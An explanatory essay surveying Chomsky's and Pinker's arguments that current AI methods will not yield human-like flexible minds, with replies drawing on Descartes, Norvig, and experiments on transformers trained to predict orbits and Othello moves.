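# Chomsky's and Pinker's arguments that human-like artificial minds are improbable, and the replies

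## What Chomsky and Pinker claim, and the ideas their arguments rest on

Noam Chomsky and Steven Pinker, two of the most widely read scientists of language and mind, doubt that current AI methods will lead to machines that think as flexibly as people do. Both treat thinking as a kind of computation, and they draw their arguments from linguistics and cognitive science, in particular from how children learn to speak and what "intelligence" could sensibly mean.

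Chomsky, born in 1928, spent most of his career at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to The Conversation, his real fame began in 1959, when he reviewed a book by B. F. Skinner, a psychologist who had tried to explain language, like other behaviour, by reward and punishment. Chomsky objected that children hear too little speech to learn every sentence that way, and that people constantly produce sentences nobody has said before, which no history of rewards can explain. Pinker, a generation younger, is a professor of psychology at Harvard and the author of *The Language Instinct* and *How the Mind Works*.

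Pinker can still take part in the argument, but Chomsky no longer can. Chomsky's best-known statement on language models is *The False Promise of ChatGPT* by Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023), a New York Times guest essay from March 2023. Ian Roberts is a linguist, and Jeffrey Watumull directed AI work at a technology company. Three months after the essay appeared, Chomsky had a severe stroke. Maté (2026), in *Noam Chomsky's wife responds to Epstein controversy*, published a statement in which Valeria Chomsky describes her husband, then 97, as under constant medical care and "completely unable to speak or engage in public discourse". His verdict therefore applies to the chatbots of early 2023, and he cannot revise it.

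In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about the dangers of AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling most scenarios of AI doom preposterous. On 23 November he published a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), and four days later Michael Shermer released a podcast episode with him, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026). These pieces are mainly about whether AI will wipe out humanity rather than whether it can think like a person, but they rest on an idea of intelligence he has held for years.

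### Grammar as something a speaker knows

Chomsky's central idea is that every speaker has a *generative grammar*, a finite set of rules that builds all the sentences of a language and nothing else. Suppose the rules allow a sentence to consist of a name and a verb phrase, as in "Mary slept", and allow a verb phrase to consist of "thinks that" plus another sentence. These few short rules can then produce "John thinks that Mary slept", "Bill thinks that John thinks that Mary slept", and so on without limit. Chomsky and colleagues call this "infinite use of finite means", a phrase they borrow from Wilhelm von Humboldt.

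The rules of human languages also show *structure dependence*, which means they refer to phrases within phrases and not to the order or number of words. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves an "is" to the front. If the rule were to move the first "is", the result would be "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", which no English speaker would produce on purpose. Speakers instead treat "the dog that is barking" as a single unit and move the "is" that comes after it.

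With a short sentence such as "The dog is hungry", both rules give the same question. A child who heard only short questions could not tell which rule was right, but Chomsky contends that children settle on the structural one. Linguists call this kind of argument the *poverty of the stimulus*. It holds that, without inborn constraints, the speech children hear could not teach them all they know about their language. Chomsky calls those constraints *universal grammar*, by which he means whatever in a child limits which languages the child can acquire, not a grammar that all languages share. Chomsky and colleagues compare it to an operating system, installed by the genes, that lets a child build the grammar of a particular language quickly and from very little data.

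Comparisons between people and machines also depend on the distinction between *competence*, what a speaker knows of a language, and *performance*, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Most people cannot follow "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased caught escaped", though it is built with rules they use every day (the dog chased the cat, the cat caught the mouse, the mouse escaped). Chomsky would attribute the failure to limited memory rather than missing knowledge. If the same reasoning applies to machines, a wrong answer does not prove that a machine has not learned a rule. A right answer may also come from something other than knowledge of the rule.

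### Minds and networks as computers

According to the *computational theory of mind*, thinking is information processing. Brain states represent things in the world, and the brain transforms those states in ways that fit what they represent, much as a calculator's circuits follow the rules of arithmetic. The Conversation counts Chomsky among the pioneers of this idea, and Pinker holds it too. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson 2022), an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. By using information, he means performing computations that embody logic, cause and effect, and statistical regularities. Anyone who accepts this theory concedes a good deal to the case for AI, because a computation that runs on one kind of hardware can in principle run on another.

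A *neural network* is a program made of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. A training procedure sets the weights, so nobody writes down the rules the network ends up following. The procedure compares the network's output with the desired output, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this a very large number of times.

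A *language model* is a neural network that has learned to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in text. It assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word based on the words so far, and training raises the probability of the word that came next. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Linguists care about the result because no one gives the model a grammar, so any command of structure dependence it has must come from text and the general design of the network.

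Chomsky's "generative grammar" and "deep structure" resemble today's generative AI and deep learning mostly in name, though The Conversation describes them as related. "Deep" in "deep learning" refers to the number of layers in a network, whereas Chomsky's deep structure was a level of grammatical analysis beneath the surface form of a sentence.

### Three claims, and who makes them

It is easy to slide between three quite different claims in this area:

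- The *scientific claim* is that current AI systems do not work as the human mind does.
- The *engineering claim* is that current methods, however far anyone scales them up, will not produce human-like *flexibility*, meaning the ability to deal sensibly with new situations and tasks without specific preparation for them.
- The *in-principle claim* is that no machine could have a human-like flexible mind.

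The claims differ in strength. If no machine could be flexible, then current methods will not make one flexible. If current methods can never produce flexibility, then current systems do not work as our minds do, since our minds are flexible. The reverse implications do not hold because, as Pinker himself points out, an aeroplane can match or outdo a bird while working differently. So even a lot of evidence for the scientific claim may add little support to the engineering claim.

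Chomsky and colleagues make the scientific claim without reservation, writing that the child's operating system is "completely different from that of a machine learning program". They do not make the in-principle claim. They write that the day when machines surpass human brains in insight and creativity, as well as in speed and memory, "may come", though they see no sign of it yet.

Their engineering claim is that a "revelation of understanding" "cannot" happen if programs like ChatGPT continue to dominate the field. The phrase alludes to a remark by Jorge Luis Borges about living on the verge of a revelation. Most readers take the claim to mean that machines with real understanding will not arrive by this route. That is probably right, because the essay goes on to describe "ineradicable defects" in the programs themselves. But the essay opens by describing the revelation as something that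 happens to us, in our understanding of ourselves and the world, so the claim can also be read as a complaint about where scientists put their effort. Even on the stronger reading, it does not cover a future in which engineers combined language models with some quite different mechanism, or dropped them.

Chomsky and colleagues write that language models differ profoundly from people in how they reason and use language, and that these differences limit what the programs can do. The step from the first claim to the second is the weakest in the essay because, as the aeroplane shows, a difference is not in itself a limitation. The argument has to identify a specific inability that comes with each difference, and Chomsky and colleagues propose several: that language models predict but do not explain, that they learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages equally easily, and that they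 may well misread a sentence like "John is too stubborn to talk to".

They also argue that programs like ChatGPT have a moral disability. True intelligence, on their view, includes the capacity to limit one's own creativity with principles about what ought to be. Their evidence is a conversation in which Watumull asked ChatGPT whether it would be moral to terraform Mars, or make it habitable for people. ChatGPT summarised the arguments on both sides, and when he pressed for its own view it replied that as an AI it had none. They conclude that such programs cannot balance creativity with constraint, and will either commit to nothing or produce anything, like Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which put out racist and misogynistic messages in 2016 after online trolls fed it offensive material.

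This conversation is weak evidence of a defect that nobody could remove. Chomsky and his co-authors say themselves that ChatGPT's programmers had restricted it to keep it out of controversy. Its bland answers about Mars therefore reflect, at least in part, what a company wanted from its product in early 2023, and one conversation cannot show how far they also reflect the limits of the underlying network.

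In the 2022 exchange, Pinker more carefully separates the question for cognitive science, whether people think and speak the way a language model does, from the question for engineers, whether larger models are the way to better AI. He answers no to the first. GPT-3, a leading language model of the day, needed about half a trillion words of training text, which he estimates equals 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children are fairly good at language after three years. GPT-3's task was also to continue a text, whereas people use language to express their intentions and recognise those of others.

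He hedges about the engineering. Asked whether each larger model would avoid the silly mistakes that the critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had found in its predecessor, he wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it", because he thinks huge training sets at best compensate for the lack of a world model (an internal representation of how things are and how they behave). He also objects to asking whether scaling will lead to "artificial general intelligence". He considers "general intelligence" a meaningless phrase, because in his view intelligence is always a mechanism for reaching particular goals in particular surroundings. He expects engineers to build "better and better gadgets".

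Chomsky says that current methods do not lead to general intelligence, while Pinker says that there is no such thing. This makes Pinker's position harder to refute, and can also make it unclear what he is predicting, since if no machine could count as generally intelligent, none could prove him wrong. Flexibility in the sense above is easier to test, because one can check how many unfamiliar tasks a system handles without first deciding whether to call it general.

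Pinker does not claim that human-like artificial minds are impossible in principle either. Aaronson asked him about a computer that simulates Einstein's brain neuron by neuron and runs it a thousand times faster. Pinker replied that current AI is not heading that way and that a faster Einstein would not obviously deserve the name "superintelligence", but he did not say that the simulation would be unable to think. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* quotes him as still holding in 2026 that any intelligent system is a mechanism, good at some problems and not at others. His expectations have changed more than this general view. In 2022 he admitted that deep learning had refuted his intuitions about what such networks could do. In his letter of September 2026 he conceded that he had underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*,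 a Chinese news item based on a report by The Decoder.

Neither Chomsky nor Pinker bases his argument on consciousness. Pinker mentions sentience in the 2022 exchange only to dismiss it. In the 2023 essay, the only statement that a machine is not conscious comes from ChatGPT, in a reply to Watumull. Chomsky could hardly make consciousness the test, since he thinks children build their grammars without being aware of it.

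### Whether submarines swim

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging machines by whether they could pass for human in a question-and-answer game. He thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless" to deserve discussion (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Turing Test*). Chomsky agrees in an essay on Turing's game. He thinks that whether to say a machine "thinks" is a decision about how to use a word, like whether to say that submarines swim. English speakers happen not to say that submarines swim, and we learn nothing about submarines from that. Nintil's *All aboard the Turing Submarine* quotes a magazine's paraphrase of this point, that a submarine is no less of an achievement because it cannot do the backstroke, and includes a similar remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra.

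Nintil complains that people use the submarine comparison to argue that only a machine's behaviour matters and that it is pointless to ask what goes on inside. Chomsky can't mean this, because he and his colleagues criticise ChatGPT for what goes on inside it. A better reading is that choosing a word doesn't answer the real questions, just as we learn nothing about fish by calling a submarine's motion swimming.

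This view is in some tension with the 2023 essay, in which Chomsky and colleagues write of "true intelligence" and, after giving an example of a causal explanation, say "That is thinking". If "thinking" is a matter of usage, a critic may ask what "true" adds. On a charitable reading, they mean intelligence of the human kind, and these passages restate the scientific claim in grander language. Pinker also sees little value in Turing's game. He thinks Turing replaced the problem of defining intelligence with the problem of fooling an observer, and that observers are easy to fool.

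### Where the two men differ

Chomsky and Pinker both believe that language has an inborn basis, but they disagree about where that basis came from. Pinker thinks it evolved by natural selection. In 1990 he and the psychologist Paul Bloom argued that language, like the eye, has the kind of complex, useful design that only natural selection explains. Chomsky has long been sceptical of such accounts. In 2002 he and the biologists Marc Hauser and Tecumseh Fitch proposed that the only part of the language faculty unique to humans may be *recursion*, the ability to put a phrase inside another phrase of the same kind, and that it may have evolved for some purpose other than communication.

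They also disagree about how much of the mind is specialised. Chomsky thinks of language as a separate faculty, but he and his colleagues write that it enables the human mind to create ideas and theories of universal reach. They call the mind as a whole "a surprisingly efficient and even elegant system". Pinker sees the mind as a large collection of mechanisms that natural selection fitted to different problems, serving goals as varied as comfort, curiosity, status and the welfare of one's family.

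Their disagreement implies different tasks for an engineer trying to build a human-like mind. If Chomsky is right, people have something fairly compact that language models lack, and a machine without it will fall short however much text it is trained on. A machine could match the range of human abilities only by acquiring a great many separate ones if Pinker is right, since no single ingredient is missing, and he sees little reason for anyone to want them all in one device.

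## Conceptual arguments from creative language use and from explanation

Two of Chomsky's reasons for doubting that machines think start from everyday observations rather than experiments. The first concerns how people use language and dates back to the seventeenth century. The second concerns what it takes to explain something and is central to the 2023 essay.

### Descartes's two tests

René Descartes, in *A Discourse on Method* (1637), imagined machines that looked and moved like people, and proposed two tests for finding them out.

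One test for a mind is conversation. Descartes grants that a machine could utter words, and even cry out when someone touched it in a particular place. But he argues that it could not arrange its words in varied ways to reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it, "as men of the lowest grade of intellect can do". Géraud de Cordemoy, who developed the test in 1668, wanted a little more than this ordinary talk. He would accept that a body had a mind like his if its signs gave him ideas he had not had before, and if those ideas bore on what he was already thinking about.

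Descartes's other test is action. He writes that a machine might do many things as well as we do or better, but would fail at others, and its failures would show that it worked by the arrangement of its parts and not by knowledge. A machine needs a special arrangement of parts for each thing it does, whereas reason is a "universal instrument" that serves in any situation, an idea very close to the modern one of flexibility. Descartes thought it "morally impossible", meaning impossible in practice, that one machine could contain enough arrangements to cope with every situation in life.

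Descartes's argument about action assumes that a machine needs a separate mechanism for each task, which was reasonable in the age of clockwork. Programmable computers undermine that assumption, because the same circuits can run any program loaded into them, so his reason for thinking a flexible machine impossible no longer holds. Flexible machines may still be hard to build, because a computer with every useful program would still have to work out which of its stored information is relevant at a given moment (philosophers call this the frame problem).

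### Chomsky's version

In *Cartesian Linguistics* (1966) Chomsky took up the conversation test and named the ability behind it the *creative aspect of language use*. He means nothing artistic by "creative". Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, a paper in the journal *Biolinguistics*, lists three features of ordinary speech that make up this ability:

- It is unbounded. There is no limit to the number of different thoughts a speaker can put into words.
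- It is free of stimuli. The surroundings may prompt a remark, but neither they nor the speaker's bodily state fix what the remark will be.
- It is appropriate. Other people recognise the remark as fitting, and might have said something similar themselves.

Speech counts as creative only if it is unbounded, not controlled by stimuli, and appropriate to the situation. A program that strings words together at random meets the first two conditions, but its output is not appropriate. A smoke alarm with a recorded voice meets only the third, because it plays a fixed message whenever it detects smoke.

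Chomsky's argument for the second feature comes from his review of Skinner. Suppose someone looks at a red chair. If she says "red", Skinner can say that the chair's redness controlled her response. If she says "chair", he can say that some other property of the object did. But he can identify the stimulus only after she has spoken, so he can't use it to predict what she will say. The word "stimulus" then just redescribes her response instead of naming something in the outside world.

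Descartes concluded that no mechanism could account for speech. Chomsky instead distinguished the system that makes creative speech possible from how people use it. In the 1930s Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and Emil Post worked out what a finite device can compute, which made it clear how a finite brain could produce an unlimited range of sentences. Linguists could therefore study the system. But as late as 2017, Chomsky still called it a mystery why a person uses that system to say one thing and not another.

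Chomsky uses "mystery" in a special sense, which he introduced in *Reflections on Language* (1975). A *mystery* is a question whose answer human minds cannot grasp, whereas a *problem* is one they are equipped to answer, even if nobody has yet. If the mind is a biological organ, it presumably has limits. A dog will never understand the tides, and it would be strange if humans were the only species without such limits.

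Carchidi reports that Chomsky treats creative speech as a likely mystery but leaves open that someone may explain it. Chomsky's reason is that scientific explanations deal with what is determined and what is random, and speech that is free yet appropriate seems to be neither.

### How much the argument establishes

A mystery in this sense reflects the limits of human understanding. It has no bearing on what can exist, since creative speakers do exist, and very little on what people can build. Engineers already make neural networks whose workings they cannot explain. The engineering claim follows from our inability to explain creative speech only if we add the premise that nobody can build a creative speaker without first understanding one. If Pinker is right about where language came from, creative speakers arose through natural selection, a process that involves no understanding.

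Descartes thought that speech lay beyond mechanism, but one part of it, its unboundedness, turned out to need only a kind of mechanism he had not conceived of. The other two parts might also mark a gap in our knowledge. Chomsky could fairly reply that almost four centuries have brought no progress at all on why people say what they say, but this mainly shows that the question is hard.

Calling speech "neither determined nor random" also goes beyond what anyone has observed. We observe only that we can't predict speech from the speaker's surroundings. Its causes may still lie in billions of brain cells and a lifetime of memories. Rain has causes, even though nobody can forecast the minute it will fall a month from now. So the argument works well against Skinner, because it shows that most of what produces speech is inside the speaker. Against machines, it shows only that nobody knows of a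 mechanism for creative speech, and one may still exist.

### Whether language models speak creatively

Carchidi denies that language models have the creative ability, and takes the three features in turn.

He thinks models are under the control of stimuli. Given an input, a model produces a likely continuation. Unless instructed to, it will not stay silent, change how it generates words or start a conversation. Its word selection is partly random, but he says this does not change the point, because its operations are still determined.

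Carchidi concedes that language models are "weakly" unbounded, because they produce sentence structures that were not in their training text. Descartes was interested in a stronger sense, in which language is a means of expressing thought, and Carchidi doubts that the models have thoughts to express. He also accepts that chatbots give suitable answers, but he thinks they are suitable in the wrong way. Developers train chatbots to satisfy users, so their answers serve a fixed purpose, whereas human remarks can be suitable without serving any purpose.

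His main conclusion, that language models are poor theories of human language, falls under the scientific claim. His three verdicts are open to several objections when used as a test of machines.

One problem is that Carchidi compares a machine seen from the inside with a person seen from the outside. We know that a model computes its next word from its input because we can read the program. If neuroscientists could read a brain the same way, they might well find that its operations are also determined, apart from some noise. By Carchidi's standard, people would then be controlled by stimuli too. Chomsky based his case for human freedom on the inability of outside observers to predict what a speaker will say, not on an inspection of the brain.

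Chatbots' remarks are often appropriate by the definition Carchidi takes from Chomsky, under which a remark is appropriate if other participants find it fitting. Carchidi says they don't qualify because stimuli cause them, but this repeats the earlier objection about stimuli and so counts the same failure twice.

Carchidi is more convincing when he says that a chatbot has no choice about taking part in a conversation, but even this is partly a result of how the product is designed. A developer can have a program run a model every hour, give it a record of recent events and let it decide whether to write to anybody. Carchidi would presumably call the hourly signal a stimulus, but by that standard daylight and hunger are stimuli for us, and Chomsky accepts that such things can prompt speech without determining what we say.

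Systems that work for hours on a loose instruction make the word "stimulus" even harder to apply. Suppose someone asks such a system to find out why a program runs slowly and fix it. The system reads files, makes a guess, writes a test, finds that the guess was wrong and tries something else. By its four-hundredth step, nearly everything in its input is its own earlier output or the result of its actions. An observer could not predict that step from the original request. Saying that the failed test "controlled" the next guess would mean identifying the stimulus only after seeing the response, which is what Chomsky accused Skinner of doing.

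Carchidi can answer that the goal still came from outside the system. This seems right, and it may be the real difference between such a system and a person. An employee also follows instructions, but she had her own reasons for taking the job, and she may complain about it to a friend. If creative speech requires having something of one's own to say, then a system that only pursues other people's goals is not speaking creatively, however long it runs.

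That would support the scientific claim, but it would give much less support to the engineering claim, because a system can be flexible no matter who sets its tasks. For example, a machine that spoke only when spoken to could pass both of Descartes's tests.

### The falling apple

The argument from explanation is more directly about what machines can do. Chomsky and colleagues illustrate it with an apple held in the hand. Saying "The apple falls" as you let go is a description, and saying "The apple will fall if I open my hand" beforehand is a prediction. An explanation also covers cases that have not happened (any such object would fall) and gives a cause (gravity). Together, these additions imply that without gravity the apple would not have fallen.

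Chomsky and his co-authors also argue that machine learning stops at prediction and posits no causal mechanisms or physical laws. They say enthusiasts boast of programs that can predict, for example, the motion of bodies without using Newton's laws, and they call such prediction "pseudoscience" even when it is correct. They cite the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists look for powerful and improbable theories. A theory is improbable in Popper's sense if it rules out a great deal and so could easily have been wrong. They object that a learning program rules nothing out, because it can learn that the earth is flat as easily as it can learn that the earth is round.

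Predicting and explaining are different. A tide table predicts high water very well without mentioning the moon. But the argument also infers what a network contains from how engineers trained it, and that inference is doubtful. Training rewards correct predictions, and a network could make them by representing the causes of what happens. Machine-made mathematical proofs, for example, are hard to describe as mere forecasts.

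A chatbot asked why apples fall can repeat an explanation from its training text, so its answer does not settle whether it has an explanatory system. Chomsky also cannot insist that a network state its laws, because he and his colleagues describe the linguist's theory as a laborious, explicit version of the grammar that a child builds instinctively. If a child can have an explanatory system that she cannot put into words, so can a network. The evidence for one has to come from how the network works and how it handles new cases.

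### Norvig's two cultures

Chomsky had made a similar complaint in 2011, at a symposium for MIT's 150th birthday. He said that statistical work on language counted approximating unanalysed data as success, a notion he called new in the history of science. Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, replied in the essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* (2011), which breaks the complaint into several charges. Course slides from the MIT Media Lab (2015) summarise them. The charges include that engineering success is irrelevant to science, that accurately modelling linguistic facts is butterfly collecting, and that statistical models are incomprehensible and so give no insight.

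Norvig agrees that engineering success is not the aim of science. But he says that such success shows that something is working right, and is therefore "evidence (but not proof)" that a model is scientifically successful. He also thinks that science needs both facts and theories, and that Chomsky leans too far towards theories.

The statistician Leo Breiman distinguished the "two cultures". In one, researchers assume that a fairly simple process produced their data and try to estimate its details. In the other, which Breiman called algorithmic modelling, they treat nature as a black box and look for any procedure that predicts its output. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Norvig vs. Chomsky and the fight for the future of AI* (2011), Norvig sides with the second because he thinks there may be no simple model of what is in the box. In a passage that Bobev (2012) quotes on a personal blog,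 Norvig adds that language is partly a matter of chance, so a probabilistic model is the simplest accurate account of it.

Much then depends on whether language is more like planetary motion or the weather. If it is like planetary motion, a short law underlies the messy data, and a model that merely fits the data misses the law that explains them. If it is more like the weather, insisting on a short law will produce an elegant but wrong theory. Norvig's essay cannot settle this, but his phrase "evidence (but not proof)" raises a testable question about how far a network's success at prediction shows that it has found the underlying law. Planetary motion is the obvious test case because we already know its law.

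### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They used Newton's laws to simulate stars with up to ten planets each, and recorded each solar system as a list of positions at weekly or six-monthly intervals. They then trained a *transformer*, the kind of network behind today's language models, on ten million of these lists to predict the next position, as a language model predicts the next word. The transformer had 109 million weights, which is small by current standards.

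The network's predictions for solar systems it had not seen scored above 0.9999 on R², a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect. When it predicted one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses to them. Isaac Newton found the force that produces the ellipses, and his law applies to much else. To find out which of the two the network resembled, Vafa and colleagues examined its *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. A network that has absorbed Newton's laws should generalise from a few examples in the same characteristic way as someone who thinks in Newton's terms.

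In Newton's physics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine everything that happens next. The researchers made 100 small data sets in which the right answer was a simple function of these quantities. They trained a copy of the network a little further on each set (*fine-tuning*) and tested it on new cases. A network that used Newton's physics would give similar answers for physically similar situations. This one often gave similar answers for very different situations, and different answers for similar ones.

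They then tested directly whether the network had learned the law of gravity. The force between a planet and its star is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. After fine-tuning on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest badly. The researchers also fine-tuned it on thousands of other systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different formula in each of five samples, and all of them were nonsense. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and left out distance. When they gave a simple learning method the masses, positions and velocities directly, the same search found Newton's law every time.

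Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a collection of rules of thumb. They also tested three commercial language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments, with a number for each of ten positions, and asked it to supply the missing numbers. The numbers were gravitational forces, but the prompt did not say so. Most of the answers were poor, even though Newton's law must have appeared many times in all three models' training text. The trial was small, with five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three.

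This seems to be the case that Chomsky and his co-authors had described two years earlier, in which a system correctly predicts how bodies move but shows no sign of Newton's laws.

### Two replies to the orbit experiment

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to measure. They repeated the experiment but left the trained network unchanged and fitted a *linear probe*, a simple formula that estimates a quantity from the network's internal activity. On 50 test sets unlike the training data, the probe's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values. A similar probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so much of the first probe's accuracy came from the network's processing. When they fine-tuned the network as Vafa and colleagues had, the correlation was 0.05.

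They also suggest that the collapse happened because every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass. A network could do well on such narrow data without tracking speed and distance, the quantities that became harder to find inside it.

This is a serious objection to the claim that the network had learned nothing about force, but it doesn't show that the network had learned Newton's law. The probe's estimates were off by about 25 per cent on average, and the formula that Internò and colleagues extracted contains, besides the 1/r² term, a remainder that is not in Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out that finding information in a network with a probe doesn't prove that the network uses it. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Structure Enters a World Model* that making physical quantities easier to read out of their own orbit networks and pendulum models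 did not automatically make long-range forecasts more reliable.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept the failure and attribute it to the way positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own code, initially random. The network therefore started with no information about which points in space were close together, and it never fully learned this. Without accurate distances, it had little chance of finding a law that depends on them.

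Liu and colleagues gave the network the coordinates as plain numbers, added noise during training so that small errors would not build up, and varied how many earlier positions it received. With 100 positions, the network represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9), so its model resembled Kepler's. With only two, it represented the force almost perfectly (0.999), and its model resembled Newton's. Two positions are enough in Newton's physics because they fix where the planet is and how fast it is moving.

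Both sides can use this result. It refutes the general claim that machine learning never arrives at physical laws, at least if an accurate internal representation of force counts as arriving at one, as the comparison with the child's grammar suggests it should. Liu and colleagues concede that their network does not write down Newton's equations, but they needed to build in only a preference for the recent past, not any physics.

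But they had to build that in. With a long memory, the network fitted ellipses, and training did not discourage this, because the ellipse-fitting network made better long-range forecasts. Chomsky has always held that a learner finds the right theory only if something restricts the theories it considers, and here a restriction made the difference. He and his critics disagree about how strong the restriction has to be for learning language, and whether it has to be specific to language.

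### Boards inside Othello networks

An older line of research gives a more favourable picture. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on written records of Othello, a game in which two players place black and white tiles on a board of 64 squares. The records listed only moves and did not describe the board. Li and colleagues reported that they could read the position of the tiles from the network's internal activity. They also reported that when they altered this internal board, the network's predicted moves changed to match, which indicates that the network used the information. In the same year Neel Nanda and colleagues found that probes, the tools used to read such information from a network, give different results depending on whether tiles are described by colour or by whose turn it is.

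In 2024, however, a group writing on the forum LessWrong concluded that such a network computes its board with a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that together usually give the right answer. Vafa and colleagues then applied their own test to Othello. Their transformer's top-ranked move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. But when they fine-tuned it on small new tasks, it was no better at treating two move sequences that led to the same position alike than a network that had not been trained on any games (0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect).

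Internò's objection to fine-tuning may apply here too, and the same paper contains a contrary result. A transformer with earlier training on games correctly identified which colour had more tiles on the board 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one without that training. It had evidently learned something about the board that was useful for more than choosing moves.

In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a network of a different design to reconstruct the whole board. Its reconstructions often had tiles of the wrong colour, but the legal moves were frequently the same as on the real board. This suggests that the network had recovered as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move.

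The orbit network with the long memory had likewise learned ellipses, which were all its forecasts required. A language model has to predict text about physics, cooking, law and family quarrels, so a representation of causes might help it more often than it would help a network that predicts only orbits. Experiments on small networks trained on a single subject cannot show whether it does.

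## Pinker's argument that intelligence is many mechanisms and not one quantity

Pinker thinks there is no such thing as general intelligence, although many people see a language model that can answer questions about physics, cooking and law as a step towards it. He had expressed scepticism about AI doomsday scenarios in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and he gave his reasons at length in two exchanges with Aaronson in the summer of 2022.

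### From goals and environments to gadgets

Written out in steps, the argument in Pinker's first essay of 2022 runs roughly like this:

1. Intelligence is the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment.
2. The same behaviour can be intelligent for one goal or environment and stupid for another. A good basketball strategy for a team that wants to win is a bad one for a team that wants to lose, and a strategy that works under professional rules may fail under college rules.
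3. A goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent in itself (Pinker credits David Hume), so something outside the system has to supply it.
4. No physical system can foresee everything in its world "down to the last butterfly wing-flap".
5. So there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments.
6. So there will be no all-powerful superintelligence and no "wonder algorithm", only better and better gadgets.

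Pinker accepts that psychologists measure something when they measure "general intelligence" in people, but he compares it to horsepower, a meaningful number that doesn't explain how cars move. A petrol car and an electric car can have the same horsepower although their engines have almost nothing in common. Building a better engine requires knowing about pistons or magnets, and Pinker thinks understanding AI likewise requires looking at particular algorithms and what each can do.

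The weak point is step 5, where "an intelligence" can mean two things. If it means success at one goal in one environment, there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, but this doesn't show how many machines are needed, since one machine might achieve many goals, as a master key opens many locks. If it means a separate mechanism, the conclusion is much more interesting, but steps 1 to 4 don't support it. The same player can learn both professional and college rules, presumably with the same brain. Descartes similarly assumed that a machine would need a special arrangement of parts for everything it did.

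Step 6 also combines the conclusion that no machine will be an omniscient solver of every problem with the conclusion that no machine will be better than people at everything. Only the first follows from step 4. People are not omniscient either, so a machine could outdo them without foreseeing everything.

### A faster Einstein

Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of general intelligence and instead offered an example, the sped-up simulation of Einstein. Given the physics of 1904, this machine would reach special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Einstein took about one year to reach the first and eleven to reach the second. Aaronson then added sped-up copies of the mathematicians John von Neumann and Srinivasa Ramanujan, Jane Austen, and Pinker, all able to work together. He expected almost anyone to call these machines superintelligent. If the computational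 theory of mind is true, such machines are possible, and whether anyone can build them is a question for engineers instead of philosophers.

Pinker replied that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein", citing quantum physics and Einstein's belief in the early 1950s that only a world government could save mankind. Thinking faster does not correct bad judgement. A sped-up Bertrand Russell would need only nanoseconds to recommend, as the real one did, that America threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear bombs unless it submitted to world government. This is a fair point about any one genius, but it is less effective against the group, in which others can handle the subjects that Einstein was bad at. The group might be better than any living person at each of a great many things, even if it consists of many different mechanisms.

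Pinker also argued that increasing speed by a fixed factor makes little difference to problems that grow exponentially. Suppose that each extra symbol in a scientific theory doubles the number of possible theories. A machine that checks theories a thousand times faster can then search theories only about ten symbols longer, because ten doublings multiply the number by 1,024. Finding the right theory depends on knowing where to look, which Pinker attributes to the quality of a mind rather than its speed. Aaronson seems right to object that this changes his example. His machine is a faster simulation of Einstein, so it already has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts.

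Pinker's remaining objection, that science depends on experiments and observations as well as thought, is harder to answer. Particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials produce data only as fast as physical processes allow. Astronomers used the solar eclipse of 1919 to test general relativity's prediction about starlight, and they would have had to wait for an eclipse however fast Einstein thought. So science would not advance a thousand times faster just because scientists did their thinking that much faster. This limits how much a superintelligence could do in a year, but it gives no reason to think that people would keep up with it.

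### Superman and the digital computer

A month later Aaronson published a second round, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, in which Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Anyone can define "superpower" as flight, X-ray vision, enormous strength and so on, and would recognise a person who had it, but no advanced kind of body produces all these abilities together. Anabolic steroids make people faster and stronger, but no dose would turn anyone into Superman. Engineers have built machines that fly and machines that see X-rays, each with its own technology, and the word "superpower" would not help anyone understand them. Pinker thinks "superintelligence" is a similar list of wishes, and he groups it with "miracle", "perpetual motion machine" and "square circle", which can be defined but not physically realised.

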